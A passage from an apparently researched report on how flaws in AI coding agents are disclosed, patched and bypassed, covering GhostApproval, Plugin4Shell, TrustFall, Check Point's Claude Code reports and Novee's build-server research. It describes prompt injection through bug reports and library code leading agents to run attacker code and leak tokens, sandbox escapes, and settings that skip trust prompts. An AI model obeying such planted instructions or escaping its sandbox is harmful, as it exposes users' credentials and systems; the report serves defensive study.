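| GhostApproval in Amazon Q Developer | AWS | 83 |
| GhostApproval in Cursor | Cursor | 98 |
| Sign-in flaw in OpenCode | Anomaly | 30 |

The median of these seven intervals is 61 days, but that is not a reliable figure for the industry, because the table includes only flaws that a vendor fixed and so leaves out the slowest cases. When Wiz published, Windsurf had gone 128 days without a fix and Augment 144. Including those two raises the median to 83 days, although their fix dates are unknown. Anthropic rejected the GhostApproval report it received, so that case has no interval.

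The cases are also too few and too similar to support a ranking of vendors. Three of the seven concern one product, and three others came from a single research project. The researchers chose which flaws to write about, and some flaws were harder to fix than others. A fix also protects users only once it is installed. AWS could send its fix to most customers automatically, but anyone with an old copy of OpenCode remains exposed until they update it.

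### One flaw in four agents

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, describes a plugin flaw that the vendors of Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI had to fix separately. None of the four agents checked that it had fetched the pinned version of a plugin, so an attacker could substitute another. According to Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, the agent has to compare what it fetched with the pinned version and stop if they differ.

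The flaw could also affect people who had installed a plugin long before. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. Help Net Security explains that users could therefore receive the substitute without doing anything, the next time the marketplace approved a new version.

AIR found the flaw in May and notified all four vendors in June. Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes by the time AIR published its findings. Microsoft hadn't fixed Copilot, and Google didn't intend to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. Google advised users to move to Antigravity, which doesn't use the same pinning system. Moving avoids this attack, but Antigravity may not protect users if a plugin's author later replaces the code.

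Telling all the vendors at about the same time was sensible. If only OpenAI had known, its fix would have exposed the other three, because Codex's source code is public and anyone who read the change could have looked for the same mistake elsewhere. GhostApproval's notices were more spread out, with three weeks between the first and the last. Simultaneous notice also has drawbacks, since more people know the secret and the slowest vendor can hold up the rest. Researchers can limit the delay by giving every vendor the same deadline and extending it only for one that is visibly working on a fix.

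By September, Microsoft had had between eleven and sixteen weeks to fix the flaw in Copilot. Publication exposed Copilot's users to attackers who now knew about the flaw, but it also let those users protect themselves. GitHub doesn't allow the kind of branch name that the attack needed, so a company could protect itself by accepting plugins only from GitHub until Microsoft released a fix. AIR acknowledges that this works but objects that it excludes other hosts that the agents officially support. Gemini CLI's users had even less to gain from further secrecy, because no fix was coming and they needed to know that they should stop using it.

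AIR says the flaw affected "millions of agents". That seems to be the number of agents in use, and far fewer people are likely to have installed a plugin from a host where the attack works. The firm also says that customers of its own marketplace and filter weren't affected. The flaw was real enough that two vendors thought it worth fixing, but the scale of the danger is much less certain.

### When the problem is a shared convention

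Adversa AI argues that some problems can't be disclosed to a vendor, because they come from a convention that several products share. Its example is TrustFall, since no single company can change how all four agents start a project's MCP servers.

OX Security had a similar problem with the Model Context Protocol itself. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that the firm found an application, GPT Researcher, that let users specify the program to start as an MCP server and ran whatever they entered. OX first suspected a library from LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original code for the protocol. Both companies replied that the behaviour was expected. Anthropic later changed its security policy to advise caution with this kind of server, but left developers responsible for using it safely.

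Anthropic's position is partly reasonable. The code for local MCP servers is meant to start a program, and the danger arises when an application lets strangers choose which one. The application's developers can fix that, and several did. OX Security made more than 30 separate disclosures and obtained at least ten CVEs rated high or critical. But if so many developers made the same mistake, a single safer default in the shared code would probably have prevented many of those mistakes.

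So Adversa AI is only partly right. A researcher can disclose a problem with a shared convention to whoever maintains it and to each company that has adopted it. This is slow, and the maintainer may refuse to act, but the companies can still act on their own. If every vendor answers that the product works as designed, an embargo protects nobody, because no fix is coming. The researcher might as well publish and let users decide whether they accept the design.

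### Fixes that nobody announces

Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, fixed a flaw without telling users that it had existed. According to The Hacker News, a malicious MCP server could run a program on a developer's Windows machine when the developer signed in to that server. Pillar Security reported this on 29 August, and Anomaly fixed it on 28 September, in a change it described as reorganising the code that opens a browser. Neither that description nor the release notes mentioned security. Anomaly published no advisory and requested no CVE. When Pillar asked it to reconsider, Anomaly replied that a malicious MCP server was outside its threat model.

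This was consistent with Anomaly's security policy, which places user-configured MCP servers outside its trust boundary. Still, developers with older versions had good reason to update. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reports Pillar's warning that the silence left them unaware of the risk. Without a CVE, scanners won't flag their copies, and because OpenCode's code is public, an attacker could study the change and work out what it fixed. Anomaly could have kept its view of what counts as a vulnerability and still published a short notice asking Windows users to update.

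However, Pillar's proposed severity of 9.8 out of 10 looks too high. The attacker needed control of a remote server that the developer had added, and the developer had to start the sign-in. In version 3.1 of CVSS, the usual scoring system, a flaw that requires user action can't score above 9.6. The flaw was still serious, because an attacker can later gain control of a server that was harmless when the developer added it. A nearly identical flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects agents to remote servers, received a CVE in 2025.

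Anomaly has published advisories for other flaws in OpenCode this year, but it had drawn a similar complaint before. In Security.NL's *Lek in OpenCode laat websites willekeurige code op systeem gebruikers uitvoeren*, the researcher Vladimir Panteleev says that Anomaly quietly patched a flaw that let any website run code on a machine where OpenCode was open. The flaw had a CVE, but OpenCode didn't seem to mention it anywhere.

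Vendors can also pay for a report without disclosing the flaw publicly. Daily AI Bites, a site that names no authors, claims that a $500 bounty for a prompt injection attack on GitHub Copilot in March 2026 led to neither a CVE nor an advisory. The claim still needs confirmation from the researcher or GitHub. How much the lack of disclosure matters depends on the fix. If the vendor repairs a service on its own servers, every user gets the repair at once, and a CVE is mostly useful as a public record. But if users have to update a program or change a workflow, someone has to tell them. Bounty terms that forbid the researcher to publish can make it less likely that users find out.

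### What European law has required since September 2026

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attacks, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. These reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. Similar duties apply to severe incidents that compromise a product's security.

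Most findings by researchers don't trigger these duties, because the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. An authorised red team exercise doesn't count, and neither would Pillar's discovery in OpenCode by itself. But the Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness in a product that a cyber threat can exploit, with no exception for weaknesses outside the vendor's threat model. If criminals began to exploit behaviour that a vendor had dismissed as working as designed, the vendor might have to report it. It is unclear how strictly regulators will read this definition.

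From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also have a disclosure policy and a contact address, and must publish information about the vulnerabilities they fix. If they have a good reason, they may delay publication while users install the update. These rules should reduce the number of companies with no reporting channel, and would make a silent fix much harder to justify. They will do less for skills and MCP servers written by volunteers, because the Act largely exempts open-source software that nobody offers commercially.

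### Embargoes when others can find the same flaw

An embargo is useful only while attackers don't know about the flaw, and AI models may be shortening that time. In April 2026 the open-source maintainer Jeremy Stanley wrote on oss-security, a public mailing list, that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as easy for others to find, and to stop handling such reports in secret. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle replied in May that maintainers of Linux and of several programs that look up internet addresses seemed to agree. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (ROI AI, 2026) quotes both men and argues against this approach.

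ROI AI, which posted from a sales address, argued that private reports let maintainers work at their own pace, while public ones put them under pressure and give attackers a guide. Jacob Bachmeyer, another participant, answered that fewer people can work on a flaw under embargo, so the fix may take longer, and an attacker with the same tool may find the flaw in the meantime. He suggested that duplicate reports could be a signal to end an embargo early. ROI AI had said the day before that it had sent about a dozen reports to one project and nobody had called them duplicates, but Bachmeyer pointed out that overloaded maintainers may have stopped answering.

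The disagreement depends largely on how quickly others find the same flaw. Suppose a fix takes 60 days under embargo and attackers have the same chance of finding the flaw on each day.

| Daily chance of discovery | Chance that attackers find it within 60 days | Average number of days they know about it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 2 |
| 1% | 45% | 15 |
| 5% | 95% | 41 |

If the researcher publishes at once, attackers know about the flaw until it is repaired. If the chance that an attacker independently discovers the flaw is 1% a day, publication would have to cut the repair from 60 days to less than 15 to leave users better off, unless they could protect themselves in the meantime. The repair would have to be even faster than that, because publication informs many more attackers than an independent discovery would. At 5% a day, the case for secrecy is much weaker.

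Nobody has measured how often researchers independently find the same flaws in coding agents, but different researchers seem to be finding related ones at about the same time. Cato and Wiz both reported symbolic link attacks on Cursor, and Forever Security and Noma Security sent Anthropic reports about its preview browser one day apart. Many researchers study these popular products, so the overlap may have little to do with AI. It is still a reason to prefer short embargoes, and to end one early if a second report arrives or attacks begin.

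Faster discovery doesn't help users if repairs remain slow. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) presents the abstract of an article in which Melissa Hathaway argues for faster repair, large-scale coordination of patches and investment in automated fixes. For the vendor of a coding agent, a simpler first step is to deliver updates automatically, since a short embargo is of little use if most people install the fix months later. Maintainers also need time to read the reports. Bachmeyer reminded the list that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had ended its bug bounty because it was overwhelmed by worthless AI-generated reports.

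### How much of the attack to publish

A working example of an attack helps defenders as well as attackers. An administrator can run it to check whether an update fixed the vulnerability, and outsiders can use it to test a vendor's account of what it fixed and when. Without one, nobody could settle the dispute over when Claude Code began to warn users about symbolic links.

While Windsurf and Augment still had no fix, Wiz published enough detail for a reader to rebuild its GhostApproval repository. In Wiz's defence, the trick is decades old, and a competent attacker could have rebuilt the repository from a one-sentence description. But the example installed an attacker's login key, even though changing a harmless file outside the project would have proved the same point. Researchers can first publish a harmless version and the settings that reduce the risk, then add the rest once the remaining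 vendors have released fixes or made clear that they won't.

Publishing text that fools a model calls for more caution than publishing a flaw in a harness. A vendor can fix a missing check, and the published example then works only on old versions. Prompt injection rarely has a complete fix, and wording that works against one model often works against others. A public report can describe where the agent read the text, what action it was meant to trigger and how often it worked. That is enough for most defenders, and the researcher can send the exact wording privately to the vendors whose products it affects.

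## How configuration-loading flaws are fixed, and why fixes get bypassed

A vendor that accepts a report of a configuration-loading flaw can tell the user more before she agrees, make the harness wait for her answer, refuse dangerous settings from a repository, or limit what a program can reach once it starts. These fixes stop different parts of an attack, and researchers have often found the next flaw in a part that the last fix didn't address.

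### Four remedies

| Remedy | Failure it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A clearer warning | The user accepts without knowing that programs will start | Users who don't read it, and build servers, where nobody sees it |
| Waiting for consent | A program starts, or data leaves, before she can refuse | Everything the repository can do once she accepts |
| Barring a setting from project scope | A repository approves its own programs | Other settings with the same effect, and attacks through ordinary files |
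| Isolation | A hostile program reaches her keys and other projects | Damage inside the isolated environment, and to anything outside that trusts its output |

Suppose a stranger's repository defines an MCP server that copies login keys. A clearer warning helps a developer who reads it and decides to leave, if the harness waits for her answer. If the repository can't approve its own servers, she also gets a second prompt about the server itself. Isolation helps even if she accepts everything, because the server would run in an environment with no login keys to copy.

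Isolation is a less complete fix than this suggests, because a coding agent needs its own credential to reach the model, and that credential is usually present wherever the agent runs. An attack that steals it can work just as well inside a container.

### Check Point's three reports on Claude Code

Check Point sent Anthropic three reports between July and October 2025, and each led to a different change. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe in *Caught in the Hook* how they found the flaws on their own machines, at first using harmless programs that opened a calculator.

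The researchers began with a hook set to run at the start of a session. According to the trust prompt, Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", and the program asked before running ordinary commands, so they expected it to ask about the hook too. Instead, the hook ran and opened the calculator as soon as they accepted the trust prompt, with no separate request for permission. After some discussion with the researchers, Anthropic's fix was a fuller warning for projects with risky configuration, but hooks still ran once the user accepted.

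Donenfeld and Vanunu thought the new warning would make users much harder to trick, so they looked for an attack that didn't need the user's approval. In the documentation they found two settings that approve a project's MCP servers in advance, and a repository could contain both. When they tried this, the calculator opened on top of the trust prompt before they could read it. A tester who checked only that the prompt appeared would have passed this version, because the flaw was visible only in the list of running programs. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that servers wait for the user's approval whatever the project's settings contain. GCVE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), a vulnerability record, lists 1.0.111 as the first fixed version.

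The researchers found the third flaw partly by accident. They wanted to see what else a project's settings could control, so they used one setting to route Claude Code's traffic through a monitoring program. Several requests arrived before they had answered the trust prompt. The requests seemed to include file names and recent commit messages from the repository, and every one carried their full API key, the credential that identifies the customer to Anthropic. A hostile repository could have sent all this to an attacker's server. No program from the repository had to run, so neither of the earlier fixes applied, and a container wouldn't have helped. Anthropic fixed the flaw by holding back all network requests until the user has answered the prompt.

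A stolen key could also affect the developer's colleagues, because several keys can belong to one workspace where files are shared. Testing in their own workspace, Donenfeld and Vanunu found that the service refused to return uploaded files, but someone with a key could have Claude copy a file and then download the copy. The fix they describe stops the key from leaking but doesn't prevent the copying. They consider the download limit a design choice rather than a security boundary, which seems fair, since it normally applies to people who already have the files.

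They call the flaws "critical". GCVE lists severity scores of 8.7 and 8.8 out of 10 for the MCP flaw, under two versions of the scoring system. Both scores are serious, but they fall in the "high" band, just below critical. GCVE also notes that the victim has to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder.

### A fourth patch and the rule behind it

In March 2026, another setting turned out to take effect too early. A repository's settings could select the mode that skips permission prompts, and Claude Code then skipped the trust prompt too. According to OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, Claude Code read the repository's settings before deciding whether to show the trust prompt. MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-33068, fixed in version 2.1.53.

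| What a repository could do | Fixed | Remedy | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run hooks after a vague prompt | August 2025 | Clearer warning | Hooks ran once the user accepted |
| Start MCP servers before consent | September 2025 | Waiting for consent | A project could still approve its own servers |
| Redirect API traffic before consent | December 2025 | Waiting for consent, or a bar on the setting (accounts differ) | Perhaps a redirect after the user accepted |
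| Skip the trust prompt | By March 2026 | Accounts differ | A project could still request the mode, behind a red warning |

Adversa AI's report on TrustFall counts the last three as "three patches in six months" for one root cause, and says that Anthropic fixed each reported setting without auditing the convention that lets a repository supply such settings. The first part is well supported. Anthropic fixed the timing of MCP servers in September but left the settings that approve them in place, and TrustFall used those settings the following spring.

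The claim that nobody reviewed the convention is harder to establish from outside. Adversa AI reports that Anthropic already refused to accept four other settings from project scope, including the one that turns on automatic approval of the agent's tools. Someone at Anthropic had evidently considered which settings a stranger's project should control, even if the list was incomplete.

Adversa AI may also have picked the wrong rule. In all three of its cases, the repository changed something before the user had answered the trust prompt. Anthropic regards that prompt as the boundary, and the flaws that Sonar reported crossed it too. So one can criticise the series of patches without accepting Adversa AI's view of what a repository should control. After the September fix, Anthropic could have listed everything Claude Code does before the user answers the prompt. The list would have included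 the early network requests, because they went out in every project, hostile or not. Check Point found them a month later, which suggests that nobody had made such a list or that it was incomplete.

The two security firms disagree about how Anthropic fixed the redirect. Donenfeld and Vanunu describe a delay, while Adversa AI's table lists the setting as blocked from version 2.0.65. If the fix is only a delay, a repository could still receive the key from anyone who accepts the prompt. A tester could check which account is right in a few minutes with a dummy key and her own server.

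Adversa AI's account of CVE-2026-33068 is similarly inconsistent. One table shows the setting as blocked from project scope since version 2.1.53, but another shows it as allowed behind a red warning, which the firm demonstrated in May. The March fix probably restored the trust prompt, with the block added later. Anthropic's documentation dates the block to version 2.1.257, long after version 2.1.129, which Adversa AI tested. Anthropic has therefore moved towards the firm's position on this setting.

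### What a bar on project settings would cost a team

Adversa AI proposes that Claude Code ignore three settings when they come from a file inside the project: the two that approve MCP servers, and the one that lets the agent use chosen tools without asking. Users would set them in their own configuration, on the command line or through their employer. The firm says there is no legitimate reason to put these settings in a repository, but Donenfeld and Vanunu say that doing so lets a new colleague clone the project and have the team's tools working immediately.

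Losing that convenience would matter little for MCP servers. The repository could still define the servers, but each developer would have to approve them. A team of 30 developers with four servers would need 120 approvals. At ten seconds each, that is 20 minutes for the whole team, and each new server would add five minutes. An employer could also approve the servers centrally so that developers wouldn't have to.

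Barring projects from granting themselves tool permissions would be more of a nuisance. If a project can't approve its own test command, every developer has to approve it, perhaps several times a day until she tells the agent to remember. People who see many harmless requests tend to stop reading them, and some will turn the prompts off altogether, so the restriction could leave developers worse off.

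Moving an approval into the user's own settings can also widen it, because those settings apply to every project she opens. If a developer enables all project servers there to save time with her team's repository, she also approves the servers in any stranger's repository she later trusts. Adversa AI partly addresses this by proposing that each new server need its own approval, recorded by name. But a name doesn't show what a server runs, so the approval would have to apply to one repository and one exact command, and lapse if either changes. The environment tool direnv already works roughly this way. It ignores a project's file until the user approves it, and asks again after any edit. Even this wouldn't detect a change in a script that the approved command runs.

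The firm's general principle is that no setting should work from project scope if it lets project files run unconfined code. Hooks plainly do that, and they are the largest omission from the three settings the firm lists. If project-scope hooks were blocked, teams would lose the shared formatters and checks for which Anthropic designed the feature. If they stay allowed, Check Point's first attack still works after the user accepts, and with less warning than before, because version 2.1 dropped the fuller prompt. Tying approval to the exact hook would probably be better than either option.

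A block on dangerous settings also has to cover every settings file that a repository can supply. Adversa AI points out that a repository can include the personal settings file, which overrides the shared one, so blocking those settings only in the shared file would achieve nothing. It also describes a later attack, SymJack, in which the repository contains no suspicious settings when the developer clones it. After she accepts the trust prompt, a disguised file copy writes them through a symbolic link. If the link can lead to her own settings outside the project, blocking dangerous settings at project scope won't stop the attack.

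Some attacks don't use configuration at all. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports an attack on Claude Code and Codex that works when a user asks them to check a third-party library for security problems. Instructions spread through the library's source code led the agents to run an attacker's code, without using hooks, skills, plugins, MCP servers or configuration files. Both agents were in modes that replace most of the user's approvals with automatic ones. No rule about settings would have stopped this attack, which is a good reason to combine such rules with isolation.

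### Where isolation ends

Pillar Security escaped the sandboxes of four coding agents without breaking the sandboxes themselves. The agent stayed within its limits but wrote a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or loaded. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that one flaw in access to the container software Docker affected Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI. OpenAI fixed a separate flaw in Codex, whose harness treated an unsafe Git command as safe, and paid a bounty.

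A sandbox can also start too late. Novee (2026), a company that sells AI-driven penetration testing, announced a talk about a flaw in Gemini CLI on build servers. The program automatically trusted configuration files and environment variables there, which could make it run code before the sandbox was active. The attack needed no response from the model and worked the same way every time. Google rated its severity 10.0 out of 10 and fixed it. The remedy for this kind of flaw is to isolate the agent from outside before it reads anything, for example by launching the whole agent in a fresh container.

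The agent's output also needs care when it leaves the container. If a developer isolates the agent but merges its changes unread, the code still runs on her machine later. The same applies to workflows with several steps, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input.

### Patch and bypass in Novee's research

Elad Meged of Novee found flaws of this type in workflows that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI used on their own public repositories, and presented them at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. According to Mynavi News, three were in Claude Code, one was in Gemini CLI and one was in Codex, and the vendors fixed all five before publication.

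The Claude Code findings came in rounds. In one, instructions in a public bug report led the agent to run code on the build server, which exposed its tokens. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* describes a later round, in which data was sent out inside requests to a Hugging Face repository the attacker controlled. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged explained how the fixes guided him: "The patch itself would tell us where the boundary had moved". By the last round, he was recovering secrets without connecting to an attacker's own server or leaving anything in the logs.

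Each fix closed the hole he had reported, and Anthropic ran dozens of checks, so he doesn't think the fixes were careless. In his view, they were bypassed because the harness classified a step as safe early on, and later steps relied on that classification after the circumstances had changed. For example, a command that only reads a file is harmless if the output stays private, but not if the workflow posts that output on a public page. He recommends checking again at the point of use. For a team, that means tracing everything the agent can write or influence to find which later steps will publish it, load it as configuration or pass it to a tool with more access.

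Codex had the same problem between two agents. A workflow that looked for duplicate bug reports let the first agent leave an instruction file, which the second then followed. OpenAI tightened the workflow and, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, now documents AGENTS.md as untrusted input. Gemini CLI failed to enforce a restriction set by the operator. Google changed how the program decides what to trust when it runs unattended, and called its advisory an update to the trust model.

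Meged prefers Google's approach. He argues that paying a bounty for every bypass lets a vendor treat each one as closed while the underlying weakness remains. His argument has some merit, but a vendor can release a narrow patch within a week and then spend months on a redesign. A narrow patch is quick and unlikely to break other people's workflows, which matters while users are exposed. The count of three findings to one is also weak evidence of whose fix was better, because a researcher who keeps returning to one product will find more flaws in it. To compare the fixes, somebody would have to attack Google's new rules as persistently as Meged attacked Anthropic's patches.

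### Regression tests and retests

Developers run a regression test before each release to check that an old flaw hasn't come back. For configuration loading, the test can use a small repository with a harmless program in place of the original attack. The test opens the repository in the agent on a clean machine, leaves the trust prompt unanswered for a minute, and fails if a program from the project starts, any request leaves the machine, or the prompt never appears. It then accepts the prompt and checks that nothing starts beyond what the prompt described.

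Developers can do most of the audit that Adversa AI asked for by generating one such repository for each documented setting and repeating the test in every settings file and in non-interactive mode. These tests would probably have caught Check Point's second and third findings as well as CVE-2026-33068. They need to be automated, because Claude Code's version number has risen from 2.1.129 to at least 2.1.257 since May, and nobody can repeat dozens of manual checks that often.

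Later changes can undo a fix. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026) claims that Claude Code stopped enforcing its deny rules on any chain of more than 50 commands, because checking them all used too many resources. The firm exaggerates when it says this breaks the "entire security model", since deny rules are one protection among several. But if the account is right, a test with a chain of 51 harmless commands would have exposed the problem. A test can't prevent a deliberate change, such as the shorter trust prompt in version 2.1, but it can at least make someone explain why the old requirement no longer applies.

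The person who reported a flaw should also test the fix, preferably before release, because she knows which nearby routes she considered and set aside. She needs to run the attack on both the old and new versions. If it fails on both, her test is faulty and tells her nothing about the fix. She should then vary the attack by putting the same setting in another file, using a different setting that has the same effect, and triggering the same action at a different moment. Check Point's second report came from examining the first fix in this way.

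Reproducing a flaw and confirming its repair are separate jobs. Cantina's *Repository settings can skip the workspace trust prompt*, the reporter's page on CVE-2026-33068, sets a standard for reproducing flaws, since the firm publishes only after it has reproduced the behaviour, confirmed its impact and coordinated a remedy. To help confirm repairs, reporters could also give the version on which they last saw the attack fail. This would have avoided much of the argument between Wiz and Anthropic about when the warning on symbolic links first shipped.

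### Getting a fix to users

Claude Code updates itself by default, and the advisories for both CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-33068 said that users on the standard update channel already had the fix. Users who update by hand can miss it, as can build servers that start from an old saved image. On 29 October 2026, more than a year after CVE-2025-59536 was fixed, GCVE listed a probability of about 25% that someone would try to exploit it within the next 30 days, as estimated by a statistical model called EPSS. Attempts against updated copies would fail, so the risk is mostly to anyone who has forgotten to update a copy.

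A company may have good reasons to delay updates, since a new version can break a workflow or weaken a warning. It could hold each update for a day or two while it runs its own regression tests, but install security fixes immediately. It should treat plugins separately, because the Plugin4Shell flaw showed that background updates can deliver an attacker's plugin as easily as a vendor's fix. According to Help Net Security, that flaw is fixed in Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0.

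Automatic updates don't repair configuration that people have copied. SC Media reports that Novee found setups like the vulnerable ones in more than 100 public repositories. The vendors fixed their own workflows, but each of these projects has to fix its own and restrict what its tokens can do.

A vendor can also respond to a flaw by changing only its documentation. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes a technique, reported to Anthropic in October 2025, that could steal GitHub tokens. Anthropic rated its severity 9.4 out of 10, paid $100 and updated a security section in its documentation, but issued no advisory or CVE. This is the weakest form of clearer warning, because it reaches only people who happen to reread the page.

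### When no fix is coming

Users can still reduce their risk when a vendor declines a report. For TrustFall, Adversa AI recommends Claude Code's managed settings, which a repository can't override. An administrator can switch off automatic approval of project servers, list the servers the company uses, and set which tools may run without asking. A developer working alone can install the same settings file on her own computer. Companies can send the settings from Anthropic's administration page or install them with their device-management software. The two methods don't combine, and Anthropic's documentation describes the second as more secure because users can't easily alter the file.

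Managed settings protect only against what the administrator thought to list. The policy Adversa AI recommends covers MCP servers and tool permissions but not hooks, and other agents need their own policies. It makes sense to test the policy with a harmless repository after each update, as one would test a vendor's fix.

Adversa AI's most effective advice for build servers is to avoid running Claude Code on changes from strangers until a person has reviewed them. Teams that must run it sooner can require a human review of any change to the MCP configuration and keep deployment keys off the machine. The firm also recommends treating every past run on an untrusted repository as a possible compromise and replacing all the credentials involved. For a developer who has opened hundreds of projects, that is a lot of work with little evidence of a compromise. She could start by searching the copies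 she still has for project servers and self-approving settings, then replace the keys that sessions in any matching projects could have reached. Finding nothing wouldn't prove she is safe, since she may have deleted the hostile copy.

A retired product such as Gemini CLI will only get less safe, so companies need to find the copies still in use, including those inside build images and old workflows, then remove them and cancel their access tokens. Google's suggested replacement, Antigravity, has flaws too. According to The Next Web, Google accepted both of Pillar's sandbox findings in it as valid, judged them hard to exploit and left them unpatched. Pillar objects that exploiting them only requires a developer to trust a poisoned repository, which is an everyday risk with these agents. Anyone who switches would be safer opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable container.
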